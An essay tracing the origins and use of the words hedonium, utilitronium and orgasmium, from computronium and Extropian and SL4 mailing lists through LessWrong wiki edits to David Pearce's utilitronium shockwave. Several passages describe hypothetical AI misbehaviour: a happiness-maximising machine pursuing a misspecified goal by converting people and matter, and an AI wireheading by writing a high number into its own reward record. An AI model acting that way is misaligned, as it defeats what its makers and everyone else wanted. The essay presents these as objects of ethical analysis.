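# The origins and spread of the words hedonium, utilitronium and orgasmium

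## What the three words mean and the ideas behind them

Hedonium, utilitronium and orgasmium are names for hypothetical matter arranged to yield as much pleasure, or as much of some other value, as physics allows. The words belong to thought experiments about ethics and artificial intelligence. The best-known of these starts with a very capable machine that has a single instruction, to maximise happiness. The machine works out which arrangement of atoms yields the most pleasure per joule, then makes only that, using cities, oceans and planets as raw material. Writers on the subject say that such a machine *tiles the universe*, meaning that it fills all the space it can reach with copies of that arrangement.

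Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasurable experience per unit of resources, which is roughly how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Orgasmium is uniform matter in a constant state of maximal bliss, with little other mental life. Utilitronium is matter arranged for maximum utility, but "utility" has two meanings. In the older ethical sense, it has to do with happiness, and some writers use "utilitronium" for matter full of pleasure. In decision theory, utility is the score that a rule called a utility function assigns to an outcome. An ideal agent acts to get the highest score it can, and the function can give high scores to anything.

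A stock example in writing about AI is a machine that values only paperclips, and the more the better. For this machine, utilitronium is paperclips, as Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior write in *Utilitronium*, a wiki entry from the online forum LessWrong. Paperclips are neither hedonium nor orgasmium, because they feel nothing, and both of those need someone, however rudimentary, to feel the pleasure. If the machine valued only pleasure instead, its utilitronium would be hedonium. An early draft of the same entry, which PeerInfinity started, includes a guess that this would in practice be a very efficient computer running simulated minds in the highest pleasure a mind can have.

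LessWrong treats hedonium and orgasmium as synonyms. This is mostly harmless, but the definitions differ. The definition of hedonium states a goal without specifying what would achieve it, whereas the definition of orgasmium describes a particular result. If intense pleasure turned out to need memory, anticipation and some contrast with duller moments, hedonium would consist of fairly rich minds with changing moods, and it would not be orgasmium.

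"Per unit of resources" also leaves open which resource to measure. Olle Häggström's *Here Be Dragons* (2016), in a sentence quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *hedonium*, uses pleasure per unit of mass. The matter with the most pleasure per joule could be different, since the pattern with the most pleasure per kilogram might also use the most energy.

### Computronium, the model for the other words

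An older word, computronium, lies behind all three. It now means hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, but in the earliest use found it had a slightly different meaning, a flexible "element" that can mimic all other elements and particles, "real or imagined". That use comes from I. Amato's article "Computronium: The 'Element' That Imitates", published in *Science News* on 17 February 1990. The article reported that Tommaso Toffoli, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought of a machine called CAM-8 as computronium. Wiktionary's entry for *computronium* quotes the sentence.

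CAM-8 ran cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each in one of a few states. At every tick, each cell updates by the same rule, based only on nearby cells. Depending on the rule, the grid can behave like a gas or a magnet. Toffoli's computronium was therefore meant to imitate other materials, not to be efficient. The physicist Norman Margolus, Toffoli's colleague at MIT, worked on the same machine. According to Sophia Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, they coined a more sober name for the idea in 1991, "programmable matter".

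Margolus gave computronium its present sense in a 1992 book chapter. He describes building ever smaller computers as a refining process that concentrates the computing power already present in the laws of physics, and then asks: "Can we achieve 100% pure 'Computronium'?" The idea of purity implies a maximum amount that a given piece of matter could compute, and computronium is matter that reaches this maximum.

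Margolus also had a reason to expect this lump to be uniform. Physical influences pass between neighboring places, and Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, argued that only computers with the same local layout can reach the greatest density of computation that physics allows. Five years later, in *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus predicted that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be crystals of identical elements, because identical elements are easier to control, design, build and test. Any irregularity a task required would go into the program. With molecule-sized elements, a small chunk of the material would outperform all the computers then in the world combined.

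In November 1998 a reader of the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology), asked Eugene Leitl, a frequent contributor, whether he had coined "computronium". Leitl (1998) replied with the passage from *Crystalline Computation*, including its reference to the 1992 chapter. Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction encyclopedia, nevertheless credits the term to Leitl. This mistake is easy to make when a word spreads by mailing list, because the person who uses it most looks like its inventor.

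The ending "-tronium" comes from "neutronium", according to Wiktionary, which explains "computronium" as a blend of "computer" and "neutronium". The chemist Andreas von Antropoff coined "neutronium" in 1926 for an element with no protons, which he placed at the start of the periodic table as number zero. People now also use the word for any substance made only of neutrons. "Utilitronium" keeps the whole "-tronium", while "hedonium" and "orgasmium" have just "-ium", the usual ending for metals. People have also long used "-ium" in joke words, such as "coolium" and "stupidium" in Wiktionary's *-ium* list, and all the words in this family sound a little like jokes, even to people who use them seriously.

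Even if it is a joke, the ending implies a substance that is the same throughout, like an element. One can weigh it, and one can make more of it by repeating whatever made the first batch. Computing power can be measured this way. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (1999), in *Physical limits to computation*, worked out how much an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram could compute, given that its energy limits its speed and its physical degrees of freedom limit its memory. Orion's Arm's *Computronium* counts the human brain as about 1.5 kilograms of computronium. The pleasure words apply the same idea to value. A kilogram of hedonium holds a certain amount of happiness, two kilograms hold twice as much, and a factory could make it by the tonne.

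People also usually picture hedonium as more uniform than computronium, the idea it borrows from. In Margolus's crystal only the hardware is regular, and the patterns of data inside it can be as complicated as anyone likes. One corner of a block of computronium could simulate the weather while another played chess. In the usual picture of hedonium, the contents are uniform too, with the same bliss repeated over and over.

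The reason is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a machine has M kilograms of matter and can arrange it in various patterns, where pattern i yields pᵢ units of pleasure per kilogram. If it puts mᵢ kilograms into pattern i, the total pleasure is

p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …, where the masses add up to M.

That total cannot exceed p\*M, where p\* is the highest yield of any pattern. The machine reaches p\*M only if every kilogram goes into a pattern with that yield, so a pattern one per cent better than the runner-up gets all of the matter.

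The argument holds only if pleasure simply adds up. If the second copy of an experience counts for less than the first, or if the goal includes several goods that cannot replace one another, a mixture can be better. Nesov and colleagues therefore hold that no homogeneous matter is optimal for more complex values. The idea of adding up pleasure was mocked long before anyone applied it on a cosmic scale. Wiktionary's entry for *hedon*, a hypothetical unit of pleasure, quotes Rosemarie Tong's 1986 remark that utilitarians supposedly add and subtract such units without "any signs of cognitive or affective distress".

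### The ethics

Classical utilitarianism is the view that one ought to maximise total pleasure minus total pain, counting everyone equally. Its classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. It looks like one idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks it into eleven separate claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so that a person can keep some and drop others. Several of them do the work in the case for hedonium:

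- Only pleasure and pain have value in themselves. Add friendship or knowledge to the list and matter that contains nothing but bliss is missing something.
- The total counts, and not the average per person. On an average view a handful of blissful minds does as well as a universe of them, and there is no reason to spread.
- One must do the best available thing. Someone who asks only for a good enough outcome can stop long before the last galaxy.
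- Everyone's pleasure counts the same, whoever has it. Existing people get no reserved place, and if the atoms in a human body would yield more pleasure as hedonium, the sum favours the hedonium.

Even a convinced hedonist may object to orgasmium. Bentham held that a simple game is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill thought that some pleasures are of a higher kind, as shown by what people prefer once they have experienced both kinds. On his view, the best matter might have to be able to enjoy poetry. Critics have argued that Mill's view is incoherent or no longer hedonism.

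Negative utilitarianism prioritizes reducing suffering over creating happiness. In its strongest forms, only suffering counts, so a galaxy of hedonium and a galaxy of bare rock both have zero value. Weaker forms give happiness some weight. One uses happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, which makes the hedonium galaxy better than the rock one. Any negative utilitarian has more reason to think about hedonium's counterpart, dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pain per unit of resources.

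Wireheading means stimulating a reward system directly instead of obtaining what it evolved or was built to track. The word comes from the idea of running a wire into the part of the brain that registers pleasure, so that a person could flip a switch and feel the satisfaction of a meal without eating. An AI could do something similar by writing a high number into its own record of reward. A machine that makes hedonium is not wireheading itself and may feel nothing, but the hedonium it makes is much like the pleasure-registering part of a wireheaded brain without the rest of the brain.

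That resemblance makes an older argument relevant. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that makes its users believe they are seeing friends and winning Nobel prizes. They get all the pleasure of doing these things, though none of it is happening. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse to plug in. Refusing does not seem irrational, so people seem to value real friends and achievements as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that some hedonists can give. A mother can be pleased *that* her daughter got good grades, and this kind of pleasure exists only if the daughter did get them. A hedonist who counts such pleasures can deny that the machine offers more pleasure than real life.

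The reply defends hedonism but weakens the case for hedonium. Matter in plain bliss, with no beliefs about anything, would not have the kind of pleasure the mother has, so a hedonist who relies on the reply has to explain why such matter would be the best thing to make.

### Would it be good, and might it happen anyway?

Value misspecification means giving an AI a goal that differs from what its makers want. The AI does what its utility function rewards, but the function is wrong, so the AI can achieve its goal and still fail its makers. For example, makers who give an AI the goal "maximise happiness" may have in mind a world of contented people with jobs, children and hobbies. If a universe of hedonium would score highest, and the AI is able to make one, that goal would lead it to produce a universe its makers did not want.

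This combines the question of whether a universe of such matter would be good with the question of whether an AI might produce it when nobody wanted it. Later users of the words often fail to separate the two. Both appear in the LessWrong definition, according to which an AI with the goal of maximising happiness might tile the universe with hedonium, and some of the people who believe this think it a good thing, while others do not.

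Whether such an outcome would be good is an ethical question that can be asked without involving AI. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), in a passage quoted by Wiktionary, recounts an anecdote from Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Someone had said in conversation that they would press a magic button that turned all of humanity into "homogenous goop optimized for happiness". Since the button removes the engineering problem, a person who would press it is taking a position on what is worth having, without predicting what any AI will do.

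Whether an AI might make hedonium is a forecast, which depends on how goals get into machines and how capable the machines become. Evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals is relevant to that forecast, but not to whether making hedonium would be good. The experience machine is relevant only to the ethical question. Someone may think hedonium the best possible use of matter and expect that no AI will ever make it, or think it worthless and quite likely to be made.

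The two meet in the word "misspecification", because a goal is wrong only by comparison with what somebody wanted. If the makers are classical utilitarians who would press the button, a machine that fills the universe with hedonium has done what they hoped for. For almost any other makers, the same result would be a catastrophe. Even the utilitarians could specify the goal wrongly, because their machine needs a working definition of pleasure. If that definition is mistaken, the machine could fill the universe with matter that meets the definition but feels nothing.

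## Orgasmium: from transhumanist mailing lists to LessWrong

The earliest use of "orgasmium" found is in *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who opposed creating it. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 August 2008. The date comes from *[SEQ RERUN] Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, a notice from when LessWrong readers were rereading Yudkowsky's old posts. Who coined the word is unknown. Yudkowsky did not define it, so either it was already in use or its meaning seemed clear from how it sounded.

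Records of the places where people talked about such things are patchy, so the word could easily have been going around for years. The Extropians, whose mailing list carried the 1998 exchange about "computronium", were mostly libertarian and very optimistic about technology. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson were all prominent members. In its early days the list was open only to paying members, who could not copy messages to outsiders. In June 1999 a subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, mentioned that nobody had archived the messages from that period. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was appalled that five years of messages might be gone, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. A commenter on LessWrong's *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* points out a later gap: the archive of the successor list, extropy-chat, starts about a year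 and a half after the older archive stops.

Yudkowsky started the SL4 mailing list for people who already took superhuman AI seriously. Its name is short for "shock level four", the top of a scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. Subscribers were discussing several of the ideas that orgasmium depends on by 1 October 2004, when Michael Wilson replied to a new essay by Bostrom on how evolution towards greater ability could end badly (*Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson 2004). Wilson was worried about minds that work very efficiently and feel nothing. He thought subjective experience slows a mind down, so people who kept upgrading themselves for efficiency might turn into "paperclip optimisers". When another subscriber asked why humour, love, art, friendship and parenting were relevant to the value of human life, Wilson asked what else human life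 consists of. Orgasmium, by contrast, would keep the feeling but lose nearly everything on that list.

### Hibbard's loving machines and the smiley faces

The argument that led towards orgasmium had started three years earlier, with a proposal for making AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Laws are ambiguous, and he pictured a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted machines that love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced what the machines had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines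 could also learn to predict future happiness, and take health and wealth into account.

Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, since their deaths would raise the average. He thought machines should instead follow the example of a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also advised against making machines want human company, because some people might want to be alone.

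Hibbard's *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of writings, records a May 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's own guidelines for safe AI. The best-documented round of the dispute came in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing. The draft presented the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky compared it with an often-repeated story in which the US Army supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. If a superintelligence had learned about smiles in the same way, Yudkowsky asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The sentence survives in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), in which Hibbard accuses Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth.

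Hibbard replied on SL4 on 5 June, objecting that the 2001 article never mentioned neural networks like the army's. Hibbard also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a system that recognised human happiness better than any person and would not mistake a molecular smiley for it. Hibbard had also changed the proposal in a 2004 paper, where the machine's concept of happiness is no longer fixed. One learning process keeps updating how the machine recognises humans and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward, while another learns how to act, with human happiness as its reward.

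Hibbard's most important objection was about fooling the machine. He said Yudkowsky was imagining an AI intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could tell them apart, and that what mattered was which category it put them in. Hibbard quoted this reply and answered it point by point on 15 June.

In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI trains on three human smiles marked as good and twelve other items (dogs, cats, boats and a car) marked as bad. Later, as a superintelligence, it encounters eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. One rule would classify only the two human smiles as good, while another would also include the smiley faces. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, and nothing in the new items shows which one the makers had in mind.

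A picture made of n black or white pixels can take 2ⁿ forms, and each form can go in either of two piles, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules for sorting them. A grid of three pixels by three allows 512 pictures and 2⁵¹² rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Labelling fifteen of the pictures still leaves 2⁴⁹⁷ rules that fit the labels. A real learner's design makes it favour some rules over others, but its makers may not know whether it favours the one they would have picked.

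Hibbard replied that people largely agree about what counts as human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. This improves on the 2001 plan, but Yudkowsky had already raised a difficulty with it. Such a machine needs to recognise agreement, and it might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard's answer to that passage discussed neural networks but didn't address the speakers.

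Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange on whether intelligence alone makes a machine sort things as its makers would. But the smiley is a weak example, because once somebody has thought of it, they can add a few smileys to the examples labeled bad. The cases to worry about are those nobody has thought of. Hibbard said on the SL4 mailing list that they would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. Hibbard's list of writings includes "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", from September 2012, and three months later Hibbard became a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute.

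### From smiles to pleasure

A machine built to maximise happiness might fill the galaxy with smiley faces because it measures the wrong thing. The result would contain no happiness, and a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure would be as horrified as anyone. If the makers fixed that mistake, the machine might produce orgasmium instead. It would create as much real happiness as it could, leaving nothing else that people cared about. Better measurement would not help, because the machine would already be measuring happiness correctly, so anyone who objects to the result has to say what is missing from it.

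The discussion on SL4 moved from one problem to the other within days. By 7 June Hibbard had listed conditions for a fairer test of the idea. The machine would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to simply increase their number, such as averaging. It would treat the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it could never gain by killing miserable people. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Averaging removes the motive to create more people, but it doesn't stop the machine from forcing bliss on those who already exist. Another subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, saw this at once and objected that the machine would find the pleasure centres in human brains and leave them switched on.

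Hibbard answered on 8 June that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell thought that a permanently active pleasure centre *was* long-term life satisfaction. Hibbard disagreed, because people recognise satisfaction in those who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation, and the machine would learn to recognise it in the same way. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a broad meaning of "happiness". If happiness requires actual love and work, and not just the feeling of them, then Hibbard's machine is no longer maximising pleasure. Powell's scenario also stops short of orgasmium, because it keeps the people instead of replacing them with something that feels as good and takes fewer resources to run.

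On 22 November 2007, Yudkowsky gave his own answer to what is missing. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes his meeting with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but, to Stock's surprise, said he would never take them. Yudkowsky was surprised by Stock's reaction.

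The post uses the phrase "a pleasure center in a vat" but not the word "orgasmium". It argues that happiness can be one reason for an action without being the only one. For example, someone writing a blog post with a headache may take ibuprofen, which reduces the pain, but pain relief need not be their most important reason for taking it. Reducing all value to happiness requires showing that nothing else ever matters for its own sake, which is much harder than showing that happiness is usually involved.

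Yudkowsky held that full value requires both a genuine discovery and a person who enjoys it. On this view, a screensaver making beautiful pictures that no one ever sees is worth nothing. Freedom also matters, so two futures with identical feelings can differ in value if people reached one by their own efforts and someone secretly arranged the other. Orgasmium provides enjoyment but involves neither genuine discovery nor freedom.

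Another of the post's arguments is weaker against orgasmium. Yudkowsky wrote that if happiness were the only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain how anyone could care about other people's happiness. This is a problem for the view that everyone pursues their own pleasure, but a utilitarian who wants the universe full of pleasure, whoever has it, can accept the argument without giving up that goal.

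The earliest use of "orgasmium" found for this report is in Yudkowsky's post of August 2008, about the ways an AI could go wrong if its makers simply told it to make people happy. He returned to the idea of rewarding a superintelligence with human smiles, and asked whether humanity would have fulfilled its potential if everyone ended up with a brain wired for maximum happiness, "or perhaps just replaced with orgasmium gloop". He expected readers to say no. The earliest defence found is a comment on the same post, in which a reader asked, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?"

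Between December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series called "fun theory" about what would make a future worth living in. *High Challenge*, *Free to Optimize* and *Interpersonal Entanglement* all link back to the 2007 post. They discuss difficulty, people's control over their own lives and their ties to one another, all of which a uniform mass of blissful matter would lack.

### The LessWrong entry

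LessWrong's wiki had an entry for orgasmium by January 2011. For a while it was only a redirect to the entry on utilitronium. Someone objected on the discussion page that the words have distinct meanings, since utilitronium serves its creator's utility and need not be sentient, while orgasmium itself "will experience maximum utility". Vladimir Nesov replied on 19 January 2011 that the redirect had been a minimum-effort improvement on what came before, and that the entry was now better than that. Nesov also corrected the objector's wording, saying that orgasmium experiences bliss or happiness, whereas utility is not necessarily something anyone experiences. LessWrong's edit history preserves the exchange.

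The text that replaced the redirect already included the remark that some people would welcome a universe of orgasmium. According to the same text, others use its undesirability to argue that not everything people value for its own sake reduces to happiness. This is Yudkowsky's 2007 argument restated in terms of a substance, and it works only on readers who already find orgasmium undesirable.

Later editors changed little. One added that orgasmium was "also known as hedonium" and was the hedonistic utilitarian's version of utilitronium. The entry was later renamed *Hedonium*, with orgasmium as the alternative name. Its definition stayed the same, so LessWrong still describes hedonium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness. The edit history gives the order of these changes but not their dates. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits Carl Shulman with introducing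 the word in March 2012. If this is right, LessWrong renamed its entry after that.

### The people who wanted it

The fullest defence of orgasmium on LessWrong came from a commenter called muflax, under a post called *Natural wireheadings*. The thread mentions *The Neuroscience of Desire*, a LessWrong post from April 2011, so the thread must be later. *Natural wireheadings* asks that any future utopia keep simple pleasures available, such as dancing, resting when tired and scratching an itch. Muflax wanted to go further. Until a couple of months earlier, muflax had opposed "straight orgasmium", but had then failed to find any argument against it.

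Another commenter posed a thought experiment in which you are alone in the universe and have just finished a theory of everything after centuries of work. Button A replays the thirty seconds of ecstasy you felt at the discovery, over and over, for five minutes. Button B shows you five minutes of mildly amusing videos of cats dressed as anime characters. Muflax chose A, "obviously". The other commenter felt that A was wrong but wasn't sure they would press B.

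Muflax argued from introspection. Their enjoyment of complicated activities seemed to break down into a handful of simple components, probably fewer than five, and a machine could maximize each one. They once listened to the same song about 4,000 times in a row. Boredom seemed to them a defect that kept spoiling good things, though opponents treat it as a sign that people need variety. On the need for challenge, muflax wrote, "Screw the dungeon, just get the cheese already." The other commenter wanted the challenge, and saw no more reason for their values to be only about their own experiences than for them to be only about green things.

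Muflax later withdrew the endorsement after thinking about how an agent makes decisions. One part of the agent scores the possible actions, and another picks the action with the highest score. Wireheading gives the picking part a fake action with a perfect score, which seems as good as any other choice if one considers only that part. But the scoring part has its own criteria, which may concern the outside world, and the fake action can be bad by those criteria. Hibbard's list describes a May 2012 paper with a similar result for AI, in which an agent that judges actions by its model of the world gives a low value to deluding itself. This would keep a machine from wireheading itself, but it would not prevent orgasmium, which would actually satisfy criteria that call for as much pleasure as possible in the real world.

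Muflax cared mainly about their own experience, but a utilitarian defence has to consider everyone's. In November 2011, when LessWrong reopened discussion of the 2007 post, one reader claimed to value happiness alone, "though not my happiness in particular". Someone asked whether this reader would welcome becoming demented in five years if it made them slightly happier and nobody else less happy. The reader also held that freedom matters only if it makes people happy. Cooijmans (2014), in *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, also replied to Yudkowsky as a hedonistic utilitarian, but in a friendlier tone. Cooijmans joked about smart friends who worship "the false god of preference utilitarianism", the view that what matters is people getting what they want, and wondered whether it and hedonistic utilitarianism were really the same view in different forms.

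By January 2013 LessWrong readers were discussing a post called *Morality is Awesome*, and one commenter asked whether the forum was "collectively anti-orgasmium, now". The commenter argued that being orgasmium is by definition more pleasant than not being it, so a hedonistic utilitarian who refuses to become it is making a mistake. They allowed one exception, since a human can make other people happier and orgasmium presumably cannot. An opponent accepted this reasoning but asked why anyone who was not a hedonistic utilitarian should care. The definition gives such a person no reason to, because it establishes only that being orgasmium is pleasant.

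The commenter also compared Yudkowsky to someone dying of a horrible disease who refuses antibiotics because she wants to keep her body natural. Her choice looks misguided, and the commenter thought Yudkowsky's insistence on real discoveries rested on the same kind of reasoning. The opponent replied that her idea of "natural" is confused, since her body is almost certainly not natural already, but that there is a clear difference between discovering something and only feeling that one has.

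Others in the thread brought up a thought experiment from the ethics writer Alonzo Fyfe. A mad scientist kidnaps you and your child and makes you choose between two options. He will either torture the child and convince you that the child is living happily, or give the child a good life and convince you that the child is being tortured. You will forget having chosen. Most parents supposedly say they would choose the good life for the child, even though it would make them miserable, which is hard to explain if people want only to feel happy themselves. But the example doesn't weaken the case for orgasmium, because a hedonistic utilitarian would presumably make the same choice, since the torture is real and the child's happiness counts as much as the parent's.

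One reply in the thread gives even a convinced hedonist a reason to delay turning people into orgasmium, perhaps for a very long time, though not to refuse for ever. Working out how to do it would take a great deal of science, and the first successful method might not be the best one. Once everyone is orgasmium, nobody is left to find a better method or to discover that hedonistic utilitarianism was wrong.

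## Utilitronium: David Pearce and the duty to convert the universe

The LessWrong commenters who defended orgasmium were mostly talking about what should happen to people. Discussions of "utilitronium" usually involve a larger project, in which the conversion extends to every star within reach. Of the arguments found for a duty to do this, the fullest comes from the British philosopher David Pearce, though he rejects the moral theory it starts from.

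Pearce is best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 book that proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. He wants to replace it with what he calls "gradients of intelligent bliss". People tend to return to a typical mood, their hedonic set-point, after good or bad luck, and Pearce wants to raise that set-point by editing genes. Moods would still go up and down, because a creature needs to notice that one thing is worse for it than another, but the low points would be more pleasant than the best moments people have now. If moods currently run from −10 to +10, for example, adding 50 would give a range from +40 to +60, and a burnt hand would still feel worse than an unburnt one.

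*The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview named after the book, revisits the proposal thirty years later. Pearce had not foreseen gene drives, which can spread a gene through a wild population even if the gene makes the animals less fit. He still expects suffering to last at least several more centuries, partly because prospective parents everywhere would have to edit their children's genes. In the meantime, he wants scientists to study people like Jo Cameron, who has an unusually high set-point, to find out what can go wrong when somebody is happy by nature.

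None of this requires utilitronium. Someone living on gradients of bliss can keep their friends, their opinions and their taste in music.

### The earliest uses of the word

The earliest dated use of "utilitronium" found is a LessWrong entry that PeerInfinity created on 7 June 2010, according to its revision history (LessWrong, 2010). The entry was almost empty, with a note that the word was not on Wikipedia and "isn't easily googlable", but that the concept came up in some LessWrong comments. Those comments must be older than the entry, but they may not have used the word, since the note mentions only the concept. The entry also linked to "utilitronium shockwave", so that phrase is at least as old as the entry.

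The earliest text found in which Pearce uses "utilitronium" is *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), a chapter in a book about superhuman intelligence. The publisher's copyright line is dated 2012, while Pearce dates the essay 2012 and the book 2013. He had been writing online for years by then and may well have used the word earlier.

Similar wording is one clue to a connection. In July 2010 LessWrong's entry defined utilitronium as "relatively homogeneous matter optimized for maximum utility". Pearce's chapter has "relatively homogeneous matter optimised for maximum bliss". Apart from the spelling, only the last word differs, so one probably borrowed from the other, or both from a third text. The dates of the texts found so far favour LessWrong as the source, but earlier versions of either may exist.

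LessWrong's entry was at first closer to Pearce's meaning. On the day it went up, PeerInfinity added two examples, one about a machine whose only goal is making paperclips and one about a classical utilitarian who wants computers full of simulated bliss. On the discussion page, preserved in LessWrong (2010), someone objected that the second example sounded like "hedonistic orgasmium" and that original claims did not belong in a wiki. The layout suggests that this was Vladimir Nesov, writing on 8 June. PeerInfinity agreed and deleted the second example the next day. For the following five weeks, the entry's only example of utilitronium was a material that feels nothing.

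PeerInfinity also mentions in the reply that "hedonium" and "orgasmium" already redirected to the entry. "Hedonium" was therefore in use by 9 June 2010, almost two years before the Carl Shulman post that the Effective Altruism Forum credits with introducing it.

Nesov rewrote the entry on 14 July 2010. The new text defined the shockwave as the conversion of all matter in the universe as quickly as possible, spreading outwards "presumably at the speed of light". Later that day Nesov inserted "nearly", which is more accurate, since nothing with mass can reach that speed. The rewrite also added the claim that no homogeneous arrangement of matter is optimal for more complex values.

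If Nesov's claim is right, no uniform material is best for anyone with complex values. "Matter optimised for maximum utility" is then not something everybody should want, although it sounds like the best matter there is by definition. For example, someone might care about music and mathematics but think either is worthless without the other. If a kilograms of matter go to music and b kilograms to mathematics, the value might be √(a × b). With M kilograms in total, a universe of only music or only mathematics has a value of zero, while an even split has a value of M/2. On this view, a universe filled with one substance is a sign that whoever chose it had a very simple goal.

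The claim is weaker than it looks, because whether something is "homogeneous" depends on the scale. A planet with both concert halls and mathematics departments is a mixture, but a billion exact copies of it would look uniform from far enough away. If every copy counts in full, someone with complex values should also want to fill the universe with copies of one pattern, though a larger one. Ruling that out requires the further assumption that copies are worth less than originals, or that variety across the whole universe matters. Many people believe one or the other, but the entry gives no argument for either.

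### From happiness to a cosmic duty

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce starts from the fact that the early utilitarians wrote for legislators. A legislator can change the laws on prisons or poor relief but can only guess at the effect on total happiness, so "maximise pleasure" is fairly tame advice.

With mature biotechnology, engineers who know what pure bliss is physically could manufacture it. Classical utilitarianism, on which we should maximise pleasure, then appears to require them to make as much of it as they can. Pearce calls this a disguised implication of the theory. The theory gives no reason to stop at the Earth, so they should also launch von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever material they find. A few launches would be enough, because each probe can make more. Travelling at or near the speed of light, the probes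 would convert the Galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the supercluster around it. The accelerating expansion of the universe seems to put everything beyond that out of reach, though Pearce adds that cosmology is in flux and the limit might move.

A classical utilitarian could dismiss this as too far off only by discounting the future, which means counting a benefit for less because it comes later, and Pearce thinks their theory forbids that. (Both the essay and the 2012 chapter rule out discount rates "indistinguishable from zero", but his argument needs such rates, so this is presumably a slip.) At a rate of one per cent a year, bliss that begins in a thousand years counts for about a 21,000th of its full value. Without discounting it counts in full, so Pearce concludes that if a shockwave is technically feasible, working towards it is mandatory even if it is millennia away.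 In the chapter he adds that a classical utilitarian should presumably spend most of their time and resources on it.

The duty to convert the universe is easier to derive than the duty to work on it now. Pearce sets aside "complications of uncertain outcome", which are enormous. Someone alive today has very little idea how to affect what probes will do in the year 5000, and a utilitarian has to multiply the value of the result by the chance of affecting it.

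Pearce regards the best arrangement of matter for the probes to make as an open question, even for someone who completely accepts classical utilitarianism. In the 2012 chapter he points out that nobody knows what pure bliss would look like even in brain tissue. Researchers have found "hedonic hotspots" in the brains of mammals, but not the molecular signature of what happens in them. Another problem, a conceptual one, is how to weigh quantity against intensity. The probes could fill space with as many tiny blissful minds as possible, or build far fewer minds the size of Jupiter with far more sublime experiences. Many people think the torture of one vast mind would be worse than a trillion separate pinpricks, and if they are right, the Jupiter minds may be better.

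Pearce also distinguishes the shockwave from wireheading. A person who can stimulate their own pleasure centres has no interest in converting anyone else, just as heroin addicts don't try to turn the world into addicts. Wireheads also tend not to raise children, so natural selection works against them, and Pearce expects the same to be true of machines that wirehead themselves. A shockwave would need a civilisation still clear-headed enough to design and launch it.

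### Why almost nobody wants it

Pearce reports that the prospect of utilitronium appeals to almost no one, while a life of intelligent bliss attracts at least some people. One reason he gives is the loss of self. If engineers turned a person's atoms into undifferentiated bliss, the result would not seem to be the same person. Raising that person's hedonic set-point, by contrast, would leave most of their memories, values and preferences in place. He thinks utilitronium can motivate only the rare person who is drawn to its simplicity and elegance.

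He doubts that the reaction deserves much weight. Philosophers struggle to make sense of a self that persists through time, and people seem happy to lose track of their own during intense pleasure. Nobody complains that an orgasm disrupted their sense of identity by lasting too long. He asks whether anyone would want a far more intense pleasure to stop if it were available indefinitely.

This comparison is weaker than Pearce suggests. People who want ecstasy to last longer generally expect to return to their ordinary lives afterwards. Wanting an hour of it instead of a minute is poor evidence that they would choose it for ever, or that they would agree to stop existing so that something else could have it. Nor does it help that no one in the middle of such bliss would wish it to stop, because uniform bliss leaves no room for wishes of any kind.

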